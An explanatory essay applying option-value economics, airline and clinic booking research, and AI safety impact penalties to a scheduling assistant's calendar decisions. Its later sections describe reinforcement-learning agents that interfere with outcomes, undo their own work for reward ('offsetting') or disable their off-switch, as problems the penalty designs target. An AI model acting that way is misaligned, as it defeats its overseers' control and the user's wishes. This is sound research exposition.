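Suppose a user is considering a non-refundable place on a trip to a trade fair. An important client has a 60% chance of going and will confirm on Friday. After costs, the user gains 300 if the client goes and loses 100 if not.

Booking today is worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = 140. If the organiser offers a free hold until Friday, the assistant can wait and book only if the client is going, which is worth 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 0 = 180. The hold is worth 40 because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 100. If the organiser charged for it, the user should pay at most that much.

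The hold has value only if the outcome is uncertain, the user learns something before the hold expires, and the commitment is costly to reverse. If the client had already confirmed, booking and holding would both be worth 300. If the client won't decide until the morning of the fair, the user will face the same gamble when the hold expires. With a full refund, the assistant could book today and cancel on Friday, and the user would get the same 180. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) makes this last point about business projects, where waiting has no value if the firm can always recover its costs.

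The third condition is a matter of degree. If cancelling costs 30 instead of 100, booking today is worth 168 and the hold is worth only 12. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) treats a firm's limited chances to expand or shrink later as options. A partial refund is likewise an option the user gets by booking, and it offsets some of what they give up by not waiting.

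The information also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the only news by Friday will be a colleague's guess about whether the client will go, which is right 80% of the time. If the colleague guesses that the client will stay away, the chance that the client goes falls to 27%, but the trip is still worth about 9 on average. The user should book whatever the colleague guesses, so waiting for the guess is worth nothing. If the colleague were right 90% of the time, waiting would be worth 18.

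### The factory

Investment economists reached a similar result by studying business decisions. In an example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, a firm can build a factory for 1,600 that makes one unit a year forever at no running cost. Each unit sells for 200 now. Next year the price will be either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The discount rate is 10%, so receiving 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 10 today.

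The average future price is 200, so building now is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 200/0.10 = 600

If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen, because at a price of 100 the factory would lose 500. Waiting is worth

0.5 × (−1,600 + 300 + 300/0.10)/1.10 ≈ 773

If the firm builds now, it gives up an opportunity worth 773 to get one worth 600, even though building satisfies the textbook rule of investing whenever the expected value is positive. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares the opportunity to a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The firm can build only once, and building uses up the option.

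Waiting costs this firm a year of sales, unlike the free hold, which costs nothing. In Pindyck's own example, which is the same factory at half the scale, the firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642. At full scale, the threshold is about $1,283. Below that, the firm would lose more in missed sales than it would save by not building when the price falls.

### Are the two option values the same?

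The factory's option value is 773 − 600 = 173. Fisher argued that this is the same quantity as the valley's. He put the valley's benefits into the factory's formulas, so building now became B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)], and next year's informed choice became the larger of B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ). A firm that doesn't build the factory now gets zero, but an untouched valley has some value and the planner may still develop it later, so Fisher replaced the zero with the value of waiting and choosing from averages. He then subtracted the best choice without learning from the best choice with learning. The terms for developing now and for the first period appeared in both and cancelled, which left E[max] − max[E], as before.

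The terms don't always cancel, though. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in the proof, and *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives a numerical example. In that example, a firm that waits a year without expecting to learn anything gets 600/1.10 = 545. Learning is therefore worth 773 − 545 = 227 to a firm that waits, allowing for rounding, and this is the factory's quasi-option value. But a firm that expects to learn nothing would build now and get 600, so the net gain from waiting is only 773 − 600 = 173. The difference between the two values is the cost of delay, 600 − 545 = 55. According to the same paper, Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases.

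Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, show that Fisher implicitly assumed the decision-maker would wait in the first period even without expecting to learn anything. His proof works under that assumption, but the factory doesn't meet it.

The difference matters when waiting makes a booking more expensive. Suppose the trade fair place costs 15 more on Friday. Waiting and then booking only if the client is going is worth 0.6 × 285 = 171, while waiting and booking regardless is worth 125. The news is worth 46 to a user who waits, but waiting is only 31 better than booking today because of the extra 15. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, suggests that Dixit and Pindyck's measure, here 31, is simpler for deciding whether to wait, and that the quasi-option value, here 46, better shows what is gained and lost.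 An assistant would use the 31 to decide and could mention the 46 and the 15 if the user asked why.

### When the place may be gone by Friday

Many organisers don't offer holds, and a user who waits may find that the last place has gone. If x is the chance of this, waiting is worth (1 − x) × 180, which is more than 140 only if x is below about 22%. In general, with a probability p of gaining G and otherwise a loss of L, waiting pays if

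x < (1 − p)L / (pG)

The simple formula assumes that booking now is worthwhile on average, and that the place is equally likely to sell out whether or not the client attends. The second assumption may well be wrong, since the client's plans could attract other people. If the place can sell out only when the client is going, waiting is better only if the overall chance of losing the place is below about 13%. Good opportunities probably disappear faster than bad ones in many cases, so an assistant that uses the simple formula will tend to wait too long.

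A user who loses a place can sometimes recover part of its value. If a waiting list or a later fair would let them recover half of the 180 on average, the recoverable share ρ is 0.5 and the threshold doubles to 44%.

McDonald and Siegel studied a firm that can invest at any time in a project whose value moves up and down at random. The firm does best to wait until the project's value reaches a certain multiple of its cost. With a discount rate of 2%, no trend in the value and a standard deviation of about 14% a year, that multiple is 2, so the firm should turn down a project worth 1.9 times its cost for now. They also proved that a constant risk of the project suddenly becoming worthless has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Adding a 10% yearly risk to their formula lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.33.

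Those numbers don't apply directly to calendars, because the formula is for opportunities with no fixed end date, and most bookings have one. McDonald and Siegel give no formula for a known deadline, but describe how to work backwards from it. On the last day the firm can't wait any longer, so it should invest if the benefits exceed the cost by any amount. An assistant could do the same calculation for a booking with a few decision dates, such as each evening until Friday.

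### Irreversible does not mean forbidden

An assistant that has learned to be careful with irreversible actions may become too reluctant to take them. Suppose the client has a 90% chance of going to the fair. Booking now is worth 260 and waiting with a free hold is worth 270, so the hold is worth only 10. Without a hold, a 4% chance of losing the place is enough to make booking now the better choice, even though the booking is just as irreversible.

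The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn, can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had confused it with the total advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative. Quasi-option value is never below zero, but the immediate benefits of development can still outweigh it. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, and that one should then weigh them against the costs as usual.

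The prospect of learning more has its clearest effect on first-period decisions when the choice is all or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 proof that learning never favours more immediate development covers only that case, and Hanemann notes that some conclusions need changes when development can take any level in between. Most calendar slots fit the all-or-nothing case, because a user either goes to a meeting or doesn't. A share of a computing cluster may not, since a job can start on two processors and expand later.

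### When only acting teaches

In all the examples so far, the news arrives whether or not the assistant commits. Freeman, and separately the economists Miller and Lad, pointed out that some information is available only to someone who acts. Then the possibility of learning is a reason to go ahead, at least in part. Fisher and Hanemann accept this in their 1985 reply and give the example of oil off California, where a company has to drill a test well to find out whether there is enough to sell.

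They doubt that this is typical of land development. The main uncertainty there is usually about what would be lost, and researchers can study a valley's plants without anyone building on it. They also ask how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If the information comes more gradually, the best choice may be somewhere between a minimal trial and full development.

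Learning by acting is probably more common in scheduling than in land policy. Suppose a colleague invites the user to join a working group that meets ten times. There is a 40% chance that the group will suit the user, which would make the ten sessions worth 30 in total. Otherwise, each session loses 2, for a total loss of 20. Accepting the whole series is therefore worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 0 on average. But if the user can judge after one session and then drop out, accepting is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 2 = 10.8. If it takes three sessions to judge, accepting is worth 8.4. Waiting a month before answering would teach the user little, and the group might fill up.

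The trial helps only if the user can leave. If the organiser expects everyone to stay for all ten sessions, the user learns just as much from the first one but can't act on what they learned, and the value falls back to 0. An assistant should therefore check what dropping out would involve before it recommends a trial.

### Counting it once

If an assistant has already compared plans that include later decisions, adding a bonus to choices that keep options open counts option value twice. In the trade fair example, the 180 for waiting assumes that the user will book only if the client is going, so it already includes the 40 of option value. An assistant that added another 40 would value waiting at 220 and accept up to a 36% chance of losing the place, when the right limit is 22%.

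The OECD warns against the same error in environmental studies, where some analysts list quasi-option value as a separate benefit of preserving land. It quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which argues that anyone who plans the whole sequence of decisions properly already knows the best choice and has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann agree, and see it as a correction for analyses that replace uncertain future benefits with their averages. An assistant that assigns each request a single expected value does this too, so it needs the correction, but one that works through a decision tree doesn't.

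The value of waiting may also matter less than estimating the basic values correctly. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but was much less important than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The OECD found too few other studies to say whether this is a general pattern. Waiting for the announcement was worth 0.1 in the Thursday conflict, so there, at least, a better estimate of the one-to-one's value would probably help more.

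### How far ahead language models commit

A language-model assistant also makes commitments when it plans, because it may carry out several steps before checking whether its assumptions hold. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two planning strategies using three relatively light models. "Conservative" agents planned only as far as they could with facts they had been given or had observed. "Aggressive" agents guessed any missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned when a step failed.

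In one test, the agent had to reach a coin in a known room without knowing how the nine rooms were connected. In the other, it had to find a household object and move it to a different room. Both approaches solved similar shares of the problems. The conservative agents generally made far fewer failed attempts but called the model more often. When the aggressive agents received accurate statistics about the rooms, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without such statistics, they saved few calls and still failed much more often. In the household test, however, the conservative agents failed more often than the aggressive ones when both wrote a formal description of the problem for a separate planning program to solve.

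Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning when an agent has reliable background knowledge and failures do little harm, and conservative planning when failures are very harmful or irreversible. This agrees with the theory, but the experiments had no irreversible failures. When a move was blocked, the agent stayed where it was and received an error message. The agents also had to move to learn anything about the rooms, so the tests resemble attending a first session more than waiting for a client's answer.

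Huang and colleagues also report that models treated the statistics "nearly as facts", which would be a serious problem for bookings. An assistant that treats a 60% chance as certain will value the trade fair trip at 300 instead of 140 and have no reason to ask for a hold. But the evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from aggressive agents that wrote formal descriptions and were told to fill in every missing fact. A model that has to write down a single map will sensibly include a connection that exists 83% of the time. The models did rely more on the more probable connections, and the study didn't test what happens when the statistics are wrong.

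The experiments also included hybrid agents, some of which started aggressively and became conservative after a set number of failures. For models that wrote their plans directly, this reduced failed attempts while using almost as few calls as aggressive planning. It would be a poor design for bookings, because the first failure may leave the user with a non-refundable ticket. A scheduling assistant could instead choose by the type of step, guessing freely when it searches for flights or drafts an itinerary but checking its assumptions before it pays.

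## What is a free slot worth when better requests may arrive?

An assistant that gives next Thursday's last free hour to a routine catch-up may have no time left for an important client who asks two days later. Refusing the catch-up is also a risk, because the client may never call and an unused hour can't be saved for later.

Airlines ran into this problem when they began to sell discount seats. Discount passengers tend to book early and full-fare passengers late. An airline that reserved too few seats for full-fare passengers had to turn some of them away, and one that reserved too many flew with empty seats. Reserving a fixed percentage didn't work, because booking patterns varied with the route, the season and the time of day. Clinics have a similar problem with routine appointments, which patients book weeks ahead, and urgent ones, which nobody can book ahead.

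### Littlewood's rule

Littlewood, in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005), proposed that airlines maximise the revenue from a flight instead of the number of passengers. Under Littlewood's rule, an airline sells a discount seat only if the discount fare exceeds what it expects to earn by holding the seat for a full-fare passenger.

Suppose a user has five free hours next week, and requests for them arrive this week. Ordinary requests are worth 4 and come first, and there are more than enough of them to fill all five hours. Important requests are worth 10 and come later. Their number, D, follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, so about one week in seven has none and about one in seven has four or more.

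Say y hours are still free when an ordinary request arrives. Accepting it gains 4. Refusing it gains something only if at least y important requests follow, because otherwise the remaining y − 1 hours would have been enough for them. The assistant should therefore refuse if

10 × P(D ≥ y) > 4

| Hours kept back | Chance that an important request uses the last of them | Expected value of that hour | Expected value of the whole week |
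|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 20.0 |
| 1 | 86% | 8.6 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 59% | 5.9 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2 | 25.8 |
| 4 | 14% | 1.4 | 23.2 |

Each of the first two protected hours is worth more than 4 and the third is worth less, so the assistant protects two. At least one of the two still stays empty in 41% of weeks, so an empty hour on Friday evening doesn't show that protecting it was a mistake.

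Banerjee, in *Module 1*, a set of lecture slides, derives the same rule with calculus. Let b be the most hours that ordinary requests may take, and N the number of ordinary requests. If hours are divisible, the expected value of the week changes with b at the rate

P(N ≥ b) × [4 − 10 × P(D ≥ 5 − b)]

The best b makes the bracket zero. N appears only in the first factor, which can't change the sign, so the assistant doesn't have to forecast how many ordinary requests will come.

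### A price that falls during the week

In most calendars, ordinary and important requests arrive in a mixed order. Let V(t, c) be the expected value of c free hours when t more chances for a request remain, provided the assistant decides well each time. Accepting a request of value v brings v + V(t, c − 1), and refusing it brings V(t, c). The assistant should accept if

v ≥ V(t, c) − V(t, c − 1)

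The right-hand side is the *bid price*, the expected value lost by having one slot fewer when later requests arrive. The assistant can compute it by working backwards from the deadline, when free hours have no further use and V(0, c) is 0:

V(t, c) = E[max{v + V(t − 1, c − 1), V(t − 1, c)}]

Here v is 0 if no request arrives, and V(t, 0) is always 0.

Suppose each working day brings an important request with probability 0.4, an ordinary one with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing. That again makes two important requests in an average week. The bid prices are then:

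| Day of the request | 1 hour free | 2 hours free | 3 hours free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Tuesday | 8.4 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Wednesday | 7.4 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Thursday | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Thursday, only Friday's request is still to come, and it is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6 on average. Giving away the last free hour on Thursday therefore gives up an average of 5.6. If two hours are free, giving one away loses nothing, because the other is still available for Friday's request.

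With these values, the assistant refuses an ordinary request on Monday if only three hours are free, but accepts it on Tuesday. By Friday it accepts any request. It can hold three hours on Monday, one more than in Littlewood's example, because an ordinary request may still take a leftover hour later in the week.

Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, use "bid price" more broadly, for any threshold that an airline compares with a fare. Such a threshold can produce the right decisions without measuring what a slot is worth. If all the important requests came first, the assistant could use a threshold of zero and accept everything in order, even though the hours have some value. The difference between the threshold and the slot's value matters when the forecast left out an unusual request, such as a large group booking on a flight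 or an invitation that would take a whole afternoon.

### Requests that need two slots at once

A two-hour workshop needs two adjacent hours, just as a connecting passenger needs seats on two flights. Airlines often set a bid price for each flight and accept a connecting passenger whose fare is at least the sum of the two prices. Talluri and van Ryzin proved that setting a separate price for each flight is not optimal in general.

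In their example, two connecting flights have one seat left each. The first customer will pay $500 for both flights with probability 0.4, or $250 for just one, with probability 0.3 for each flight. A second customer will come with probability 0.8 and pay $500 for both. Keeping both seats for the second customer is worth $400, so the airline should accept a first customer who pays $500 and refuse one who pays $250. Setting a separate price for each flight can't achieve this, because each price would have to be above $250 while their total was no more than $500. The best the airline can do with separate prices is to refuse every first customer and earn $400 on average, while the best policy earns $440.

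Pricing the seats separately fails here because selling either one costs the airline the whole $400, and selling the other as well costs nothing more. Similarly, if a user mainly needs two adjacent calendar hours as a pair, booking either one loses most of their value.

Talluri and van Ryzin also proved that well-chosen fixed, separate prices bring an airline close to the best possible revenue when capacity and demand are both large. If both grow n-fold, the relative shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. This is useful for an airline with hundreds of seats but has little bearing on five free hours. Five hours can be free or taken in only 32 combinations, though, so an assistant can compute V for each combination and find directly how much V falls if it gives up any pair of hours.

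An exact calculation also avoids the error of a common shortcut, which uses only average demand and so sets the bid price at zero whenever average demand is below capacity. In the example above, 3.2 more requests will arrive on average after Monday's. With four hours free, the shortcut gives a bid price of zero, but the true bid price is 2.5. Talluri and van Ryzin report that the shortcut still did well in another researcher's simulations when the airline recalculated its prices often.

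### Requests that can move

So far, a refused request has been worth nothing. If the user can recover a share ρ of its value later, refusing brings ρv + V(t, c), and the assistant should accept only if

v(1 − ρ) ≥ V(t, c) − V(t, c − 1)

The assistant should accept a request only if the irrecoverable loss from refusing it is at least as large as the bid price. Suppose an important request worth 10 arrives on Monday, when two hours are free and the bid price is 6.6. If the request can't wait, refusing it loses all 10, so the assistant should accept it. If it could move to the following week with a ρ of 0.8, refusing it loses 2, so the assistant should move it and keep the hour free.

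The later slot also has a bid price. *Online Advance Admission Scheduling for Services with Customer Preferences* (Wang, Truong and Bank, 2018) presents a method for booking clinic appointments that accounts for this. For each open session, the method subtracts the session's bid price from the value of seeing the patient then. It picks the session with the largest difference, or refuses the patient if every difference is negative.

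A calendar request might be worth 6 on Thursday, when the bid price is 5, and 5.5 next Tuesday, when the bid price is 1. Subtracting the bid price leaves 1 for Thursday and 4.5 for Tuesday, so the request should go to Tuesday. The rule with ρ gives the same answer. Moving the request to Tuesday recovers 4.5 of the original 6, so ρ is 0.75, and the irrecoverable loss of 1.5 is well below Thursday's bid price of 5.

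Sometimes an assistant can accept a request now and cancel it if a better one arrives. Researchers call this "buyback", and *Online Resource Allocation with Cancellations* (2022) describes several models in which cancelling carries a penalty. Suppose one hour is left, an ordinary request for it is worth 4, and there is a 60% chance that a request worth 10 will arrive later. If the assistant can't cancel, it should refuse the ordinary request, because waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it can cancel with a penalty of 1, it should accept, because accepting has an expected value of 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × 4 = 7. Accepting remains better for any penalty up to about 2.7, but the penalty should include the annoyance of the person whose meeting is cancelled.

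### What happened in clinics

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 2,032 appointment requests from a genetics clinic in New York. They valued each appointment by the chance that the patient would show up, which ranged from 97% for some same-day visits to 27% for some visits more than two months away. They compared each method with an upper bound on what any scheduler could have achieved.

| Method | Share of the upper bound |
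|---|---|
| The clinic's actual bookings | 67% |
| Best open session for each patient in turn | 81% |
| Simple bid prices from average demand | 89% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 92% |
| The same, with errors of up to 20% in the values | 83% |
| The same, with errors of up to 40% in the values | 74% |

The abstract reports a 21% improvement over actual practice, but these figures imply about 37%. The last two rows matter more for a personal assistant. With errors of up to 20%, the bid-price method was barely better than giving each patient the best open session, and with errors of up to 40% it was worse. The comparison somewhat favors the simple method, which had exact values, but an assistant's guesses about what a meeting is worth could easily be 40% off.

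Wang and colleagues also proved that, for sessions with about 23 places, as in this clinic, their method earns on average more than 80% of what a scheduler with perfect foresight would earn. The guaranteed minimum is about 62% for sessions with two places. For a single place, like one hour in a calendar, their equation gives 50%.

Requests of different lengths make guarantees harder. Stein, Truong and Wang (2018), in *Advance Service Reservations with Heterogeneous Customers*, proved that no method can then guarantee more than half of what perfect foresight would achieve, and found a method that guarantees 32% of it. The argument for the one-half limit is roughly this. Many tiny requests arrive first, together enough to fill 1% of a session, and there is then a 1% chance that someone needs the whole session. Accepting the tiny requests fills 1% and blocks the large one, while waiting for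 the large one also fills 1% on average. A scheduler with foresight would take whichever was better and fill almost 2% on average.

Stein and colleagues also simulated an allergy department where 28% of patients needed a same-day appointment. One method reserved a fixed amount of time for each type of patient, equal to that type's average use. With two-hour sessions and enough capacity for 94% of demand, it booked 85% of the possible minutes. Giving each patient the earliest open session booked 96%, and Stein and colleagues' own method booked 97%. Fixed reservations usually did worse than no reservations unless capacity was ample. But the score counted only the minutes booked, so an urgent patient counted no more than a routine one who needed the same time, even though the main reason to reserve time is to keep it available for more urgent patients.

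A single doctor's schedule is closer to a personal calendar. Schmitz, Comis and Büsing (2026), in *Robust mask-based appointment scheduling in primary care practices*, simulated such a schedule, with patients walking in if they couldn't get an appointment soon enough. When the doctor held no time back, these walk-ins caused an average of 110 minutes of overtime a week, compared with 15 to 37 minutes under the systems that held some time back. Holding back every afternoon left the doctor idle the most.

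The system with the least overtime used three nested schedules, each with more appointment slots than the one before. It first offered patients with a new complaint a slot from the smallest schedule, and offered one from the second or third only if they couldn't wait that long. An assistant could copy this by opening its protected hours in stages, and only to requests with a low ρ. Schmitz and colleagues had to simulate the demand as well, because they had no data on real visits.

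An assistant can also influence which free hour someone takes. Suppose some callers can only come at 10:00, while others can come at 10:00 or 16:00. If the assistant lists both times, a flexible caller may take 10:00 and leave nothing for the next caller who can only come then. If it offers 16:00 first, flexible callers will take that. In numerical tests, Liu, van de Ven and Zhang (2016), in *Managing Appointment Booking under Customer Choices*, found that offering slots in a well-chosen sequence fills 6–8% more slots on average, and up to 18% more, than showing a single list. Showing every open slot at once still fills at least half as many as the best single-list policy. Their aim was to fill as many slots as possible, which few people want for their own calendar.

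### One person's calendar

An airline can learn from thousands of flights, but an assistant gets only about fifty working weeks of data a year from a user. Suppose it has seen 16 important requests in eight weeks. The average is 2 a week, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.14 to 3.25. Under Littlewood's rule, the assistant would keep back one hour at the lower end and four at the upper end. Small mistakes do fairly little harm, though. If the true mean is 2, the user loses 0.8 out of 26.6 when the assistant keeps back three hours instead of two, and 1.9 when it keeps back only one.

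The assistant could also choose how many hours to protect without forecasting demand. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill adjust the number of protected seats directly, according to how often certain groups of seats fill up, and prove that the number converges to the best level. If ordinary requests are worth 4 and important ones 10, important requests should use up all the protected hours in about 40% of weeks. The assistant could raise the number of protected hours a little after each week when that happens and lower it by two-thirds as much after each week when it doesn't. The user might change jobs before the number converges.

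Airlines also measure value in money, and calendars have no such unit, but Littlewood's rule requires only the ratio of the two requests' values. With a mean of 2, keeping back two hours is right if an important request is worth between about 1.7 and 3.1 times an ordinary one. Many users could probably say whether their meetings fit that range, even if they couldn't put a number on either kind.

An empty hour also has some value to the user, who may rest or get some work done, whereas an empty seat is worth nothing to an airline. If this value is u, the assistant should keep back the y-th hour when P(D ≥ y) exceeds (4 − u)/(10 − u). Raising u from 0 to 2 lowers this threshold from 0.4 to 0.25, so the assistant should keep back three hours instead of two.

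A harder problem is that requests depend on which hours look free. People look for gaps in a calendar before they ask for a meeting, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that demand doesn't react to availability. Two protected hours that appear free will attract ordinary requests that the assistant has to refuse. If the hours appear busy, the important client may not ask at all, and the assistant will then underestimate how many important requests there are. Reclaim marks time as busy only once other possible times fill up, which is a rough way to become more selective as hours run out, but it has the same drawback.

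Hospitals can protect far more slots than they need to. *Using Operational Analysis to Improve Access to Pulmonary Function Testing* (Ip, Asamoah-Barnieh and colleagues, 2016) describes a lung-testing laboratory in Calgary that reserved slots for four specialist clinics. One representative clinic used only 41% of its reserved time. On 73% of days, the specialist clinics needed less time than was reserved, and staff typically didn't release the rest. On the seven days when the clinics needed more, the general schedule had room for the extra tests. The bid price was therefore close to zero, and the reservations protected nothing. Some doctors believed the laboratory was full and sent patients elsewhere. After seeing the figures, the laboratory and its users decided to abolish the reservations.

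By contrast, staff at British general practices in *You're only a receptionist, what do you want to know for?* say they keep some appointments free for urgent patients but regularly get more requests for them than they can meet.

Unlike the Calgary laboratory, an assistant that recalculates its bid price every day will release protected hours as the deadline approaches. But a late release helps only if somebody still wants the hour. If ordinary requests all come early, as in Littlewood's example, an hour released on Thursday evening will probably stay empty.

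## Do penalties for side effects protect a user's options?

To set a bid price, an assistant needs to forecast which requests will arrive and what they are worth, and it may be unable to forecast either. A user who asks for an hour at the dentist names one goal and leaves out nearly everything else they care about, including whatever the appointment might displace. AI safety researchers use the term *side effect* for damage to things the stated goal leaves out. Because nobody can list every side effect in advance, they have tried a general remedy called an *impact penalty*, which lowers an agent's reward when the agent closes off things it could otherwise have done later. Unlike the economists' option value, the penalty doesn't require anyone to say what those things are worth.

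### How an impact penalty works

Researchers first tried these penalties on agents that learn by trial and error in grid worlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; b)

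Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, b is a *baseline* state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

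For d, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route. If γ is 1, this is simply the chance of getting there at all. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σᵧ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

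The sum runs over all |S| possible states y. In a room with two vases, each intact or broken, there are four states. Breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It would give a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had to break one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

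Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to collect if it took action a now and pursued only that reward afterwards. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

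R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward and λ is the weight. The denominator makes the penalty roughly independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The baseline is stepwise inaction, so the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

The method penalises gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does this can achieve more than one that lets itself be switched off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it.

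### Sushi, vases and boxes

In one of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. Agents that used relative reachability with the starting state as baseline took the dish off the belt, because once the diner had eaten the sushi, no state with it intact could be reached. Researchers call this *interference*. Agents with either inaction baseline left the dish alone, since the diner would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

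In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it fell and broke. With the inaction baseline and γ below 1, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline removed the incentive for this behavior, which is called *offsetting*.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests, which also covered shutdown and bumping into a person. Attainable utility preservation with 30 random reward functions was the only variant to pass all five. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the shutdown and offsetting tests. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later used a single random reward function to avoid side effects in SafeLife, a much more complicated set of tests.

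These experiments show which incentives each design creates, but they are weak evidence of how well the designs would work elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each test, using a score that included safety. A designer couldn't do that for a side effect nobody had foreseen. The agents also had perfect models of what would happen if they did nothing.

### Rewarding what the agent could do next

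A third method starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that the user may want something else afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, assume that an unknown second task will follow the current one in the same environment, and add a reward for being able to do it:

β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i. Vᵢ(s) is again the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to complete that task from s. D is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

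This version has no baseline, and it again gives the agent an incentive to interfere, because some future tasks involve the sushi. The 2020 paper therefore adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have completed it, so it earns nothing for a task that would have been impossible anyway. In an environment without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

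| Auxiliary reward | Interference with the sushi | Broken vase | Trapped box | Side effects with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are averages per episode. The agent with no auxiliary reward never touched the sushi. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

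### Two hours, one talk and a weekly meeting

A small example shows how these measures would apply to calendars, though nobody designed them for that. Suppose the one-hour slots at 14:00 this Thursday and next Thursday are both free. The first can hold the specialist's talk, the one-to-one or nothing, and the second can hold the one-to-one or nothing, so there are six possible finished calendars. The invitation to the talk expires tonight.

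If the assistant does nothing tonight, it can still produce the four calendars without the talk. If it accepts and can cancel freely, it can produce all six. If it accepts and can't cancel, only the two with the talk remain.

For relative reachability and future tasks, the figures below count these six calendars equally and ignore delay. For attainable utility preservation, they use three auxiliary goals: hearing the specialist, holding the one-to-one at least once, and keeping this Thursday free. All the figures leave out the weights β and λ.

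| Action tonight | Relative reachability: penalty | Attainable utility: penalty | Future tasks, no baseline: reward | Future tasks, with baseline: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the invitation lapse | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accept, free to cancel | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Accept, unable to cancel | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Book the one-to-one this Thursday, unable to cancel | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

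With an inaction baseline, letting the invitation lapse carries no penalty, because the user would also have missed the talk if the assistant had done nothing. Relative reachability also doesn't penalise accepting the invitation if the assistant can cancel later. Attainable utility preservation does penalise accepting, even though the user has lost nothing, because accepting makes it possible to hear the specialist and the method penalises gains.

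When neither booking can be cancelled, both measures penalise the talk twice as much as the one-to-one. The assistant could still arrange the one-to-one after doing nothing, so booking it moves the calendar less far from the baseline. Ranking the bookings by their irrecoverable losses, 3.6 and 0.6, would give the opposite order.

With a longer deadline, the penalty also favours ignoring the organiser over politely declining, even though declining would at least free the seat for someone else. If the invitation stays open until Wednesday, declining it on Monday incurs a penalty of 0.33 under either measure, because an assistant that did nothing could still accept on Tuesday. Staying silent until Wednesday incurs no penalty on any day.

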